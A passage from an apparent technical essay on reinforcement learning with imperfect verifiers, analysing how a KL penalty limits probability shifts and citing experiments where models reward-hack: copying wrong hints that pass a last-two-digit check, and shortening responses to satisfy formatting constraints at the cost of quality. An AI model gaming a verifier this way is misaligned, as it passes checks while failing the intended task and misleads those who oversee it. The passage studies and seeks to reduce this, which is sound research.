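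The penalty can still change the share of false positives among accepted responses across a whole training set. If we add an equally frequent easy prompt, on which the reference model succeeds half the time and the verifier makes no mistakes, only 0.2% of the reference model's accepted responses are wrong, because nearly all of them come from the easy prompt. At the optimum, the figure is 0.4% for β = 1, 11% for β = 0.2 and 45% for β = 0.1. A strong penalty thus reduces the overall share of false positives when they are concentrated on hard prompts, but it also leaves fewer correct answers to those prompts. There is some evidence of this concentration, since human evaluators in Rao and colleagues' study found more wrong solutions among those accepted on harder problems.

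A smaller β can help when the verifier accepts some wrong responses only part of the time. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's responses are correct, and another 10% are wrong but begin with a phrase that makes the verifier accept them half the time. At the optimum, the share of wrong responses with the phrase rises to 34% at β = 0.2, then falls to 6% at β = 0.1. These responses get an average reward of 0.5 and correct ones get 1, so a small enough β favours the correct ones. No β favours correct responses over wrong ones that always pass, because both get the same reward.

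Systematic false negatives are usually less harmful than systematic false positives. If the verifier rejects correct answers in one format and accepts them in another, the policy can switch formats and remain correct. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies seven deliberately degraded verifiers. An over-lenient one reduced the true reward in every replication run, and a second lenient one did more damage.

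### A limit on how much more likely anything becomes

One guarantee holds even if the verifier is wrong. At the exact optimum, an accepted response becomes more likely by the factor

e^{1/β} / (1 − p + p·e^{1/β}) = q_β/p.

The denominator is at least 1 and at least p·e^{1/β}, so the factor is at most e^{1/β} and at most 1/p. Rejected responses become less likely. No response can therefore become more than min(e^{1/β}, 1/p) times as likely as under the reference model. Summing over responses shows that the same limit holds for any event, such as "the program deletes a file".

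The table gives the exact factor q_β/p.

| p | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 99.6 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.72 | 6,878 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.72 | 21,552 | about 1,000,000 |

On a prompt with p = 0.5, the optimal policy makes no behaviour more than twice as likely as it is under the reference model, for any positive β. With no penalty, this limit disappears, because a policy that always gives the same accepted response is also optimal. On a prompt with p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.04, behaviour that the reference model shows once in a million responses could become almost certain if it accounts for nearly everything the verifier accepts.

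The limit resembles the one that Jessica Taylor established in 2016 for *quantilizers*, which are a way of choosing actions when the measure of their value may be wrong. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a trusted base distribution might produce and picks at random from the top fraction f, so no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as under the base distribution. If the base distribution causes hidden harm C on average, the quantilizer causes at most C/f on average.

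With a 0/1 reward and ties broken at random, a quantilizer and a KL penalty produce the same policies. This equivalence is derived here, not taken from the papers. If f is larger than p, the top fraction f contains every accepted response, and randomly chosen rejected responses fill the rest. The success probability is p/f, and the relative probabilities within the accepted and rejected groups stay the same. The resulting policy is the tilted reference with q_β = p/f. If f equals p, the policy is the conditioned reference.

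A fixed f limits increases in probability to the same factor on every prompt, whereas a fixed β allows larger factors on harder prompts. A cautious f of 0.1 allows at most a tenfold increase, which on a prompt with p = 10⁻⁴ raises the success probability only to 0.001. Making success common on such a prompt requires a factor of thousands, which also multiplies the probability of any harmful behaviour the verifier accepts.

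For a limited network, the guarantee is weaker still. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the average KL divergence stays below 1/β if training starts from the reference model and follows the exact gradient. The paper then uses *Pinsker's inequality* to show that the probability of an accepted error can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. At β = 0.1 that limit is 2.2, which is no constraint because a probability cannot change by more than 1. The data-processing inequality gives a sharper limit for rare events, but it still allows an event with reference probability 10⁻⁶ to reach 76% at β = 0.1, compared with 2.2% at the exact optimum.

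Moya and colleagues also prove that no method relying only on the verifier's marks can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. Suppose we swapped the true labels of all accepted responses, making the correct ones errors and the errors correct. The verifier's marks would stay the same, and so would the whole training record. But an update that reduces errors under the original labels would reduce correct responses under the swapped ones. This result applies to the KL penalty because the penalty depends only on the policy and the reference model. The penalty can still help when the reference model happens to favour correct responses more than the policy does.

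### Do trained models keep the reference model's share of errors?

*Reward hacking* means that a policy raises its reward while doing worse at the intended task. If the verifier accepts every correct response, reward hacking cannot happen at the exact optimum for a single prompt. The probability of acceptance rises while the share of accepted responses that are wrong stays fixed, so the probability of a correct response rises too. Moya and colleagues show that the probability of a correct response can fall only if the wrong share grows fast enough to outweigh the rise in acceptance.

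Ordinary policy gradient can cause such growth because it favours whichever accepted response is already more likely. If the earlier prompt had only one response of each kind, its wrong share would rise from 91% toward 100%.

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. The examples used to prepare the model included equal numbers of correct responses and accepted errors. If the prepared model reproduced this mixture, the exact optimum would be correct about half the time. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The team then corrected the updates using the true labels of a quarter of the accepted responses, which raised the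 proportion correct to 95.2%.

Shared weights can also reduce the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Li and colleagues trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the number of verifier errors fixed. The share of accepted responses that were wrong, averaged over problems, started at about 13%. It fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, and ended at 16% when the same wrong answer was accepted on all of them.

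Training lowers an answer's probability on every problem where the verifier rejects it, and because the problems share weights, this also lowers its probability on the problem where the verifier accepts it. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, sharing a wrong answer between problems made almost no difference. The 16% is an average of ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times higher, the wrong share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Training can therefore end far from the exact optimum, in a direction that depends on which errors the verifier makes and on the size of the updates.

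### Runs that vary the penalty

Early evidence came from *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report on training open language models, which found that reward hacking occurred on verifiable constraints, such as formatting rules, when the KL penalty was weak. Mroueh cites this finding as a reason for studying RLVR with the penalty included.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Their prompts combine a request with constraints. A program checks the constraints, but not whether the response answers the request. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO at seven KL coefficients from 0 to 0.05. The reward was the fraction of constraints satisfied, so it could fall between 0 and 1. GPT-5.6 Sol rated, from 1 to 10, how well the responses answered the requests.

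| Training | Constraints satisfied, % | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 |
| Constraint reward, β = 0.001 | 41.4 | 2.16 |
| Constraint reward, β = 0.05 | 23.0 | 3.98 |
| CALIF, β = 0.001 | 28.8 | 4.01 |

At β = 0.001, the average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152, and quality fell sharply. Raising β to 0.05 prevented the fall in quality but also removed nearly all the improvement.

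The exact formula predicts much more improvement at β = 0.05. Even with five constraints, where failing one reduces the reward by only 0.2, the odds of satisfying all of them should rise by a factor of at least e⁴, or about 55, which would raise a 22% success rate to about 94%. The test used different constraints from the training set, which may explain part of the gap. The result also fits the earlier suggestion that real training accumulates divergence that does not help the model succeed.

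At the exact optimum, responses that satisfy every constraint keep their relative probabilities, so their average quality on a prompt should not change. Yoon and colleagues also measured quality on prompts where the responses passed both before and after training. Across five model configurations trained at β = 0.001, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points, so the models had shifted toward worse passing responses.

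CALIF, the team's method, uses the reference model to measure the likelihood of a response given only the request, without the constraints. If this likelihood falls within a range set by two of the reference model's own responses, an accepted response earns a bonus of 0.1. Above the range, the reward is zero, because rewarding high likelihood alone produced long, repetitive text. Models trained with CALIF satisfied more constraints than those trained with the strong KL penalty, at about the same quality, which suggests that the penalty is an inefficient way to protect quality here.

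In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested different KL penalties with a far less reliable reward. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to write programs and rewarded it for being certain of its output, without checking whether the programs worked. These rewards are not binary and change with the model, so the formula for q_β does not apply. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and approximate response length at the end of training.

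| Certainty measure | Best → final accuracy, β = 0 | Best → final accuracy, β = 0.005 | Final tokens, β = 0 | Final tokens, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2 → 9.3 | 15.0 → 13.0 | 607 | 1,460 |
| Token entropy | 16.6 → 13.9 | 16.0 → 12.7 | 8,100 | 1,038 |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1 → 13.9 | 15.3 → 14.2 | 8,000 | 1,170 |
| Probability disparity | 15.0 → 13.3 | 15.9 → 14.1 | 8,180 | 1,170 |

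Accuracy declined from its peak in all eight runs. With three of the four rewards, adding the penalty made the collapsed model write very short responses instead of ones near the 8,192-token limit. The final accuracies are not directly comparable because the runs stopped at different times. For example, the self-certainty run ended at step 80 with the penalty and at step 200 without it. Jin and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO, using rewards from actual program tests and no KL penalty. In that run, responses stayed above 5,000 tokens and accuracy reached 15.4% by step 100 without collapsing.
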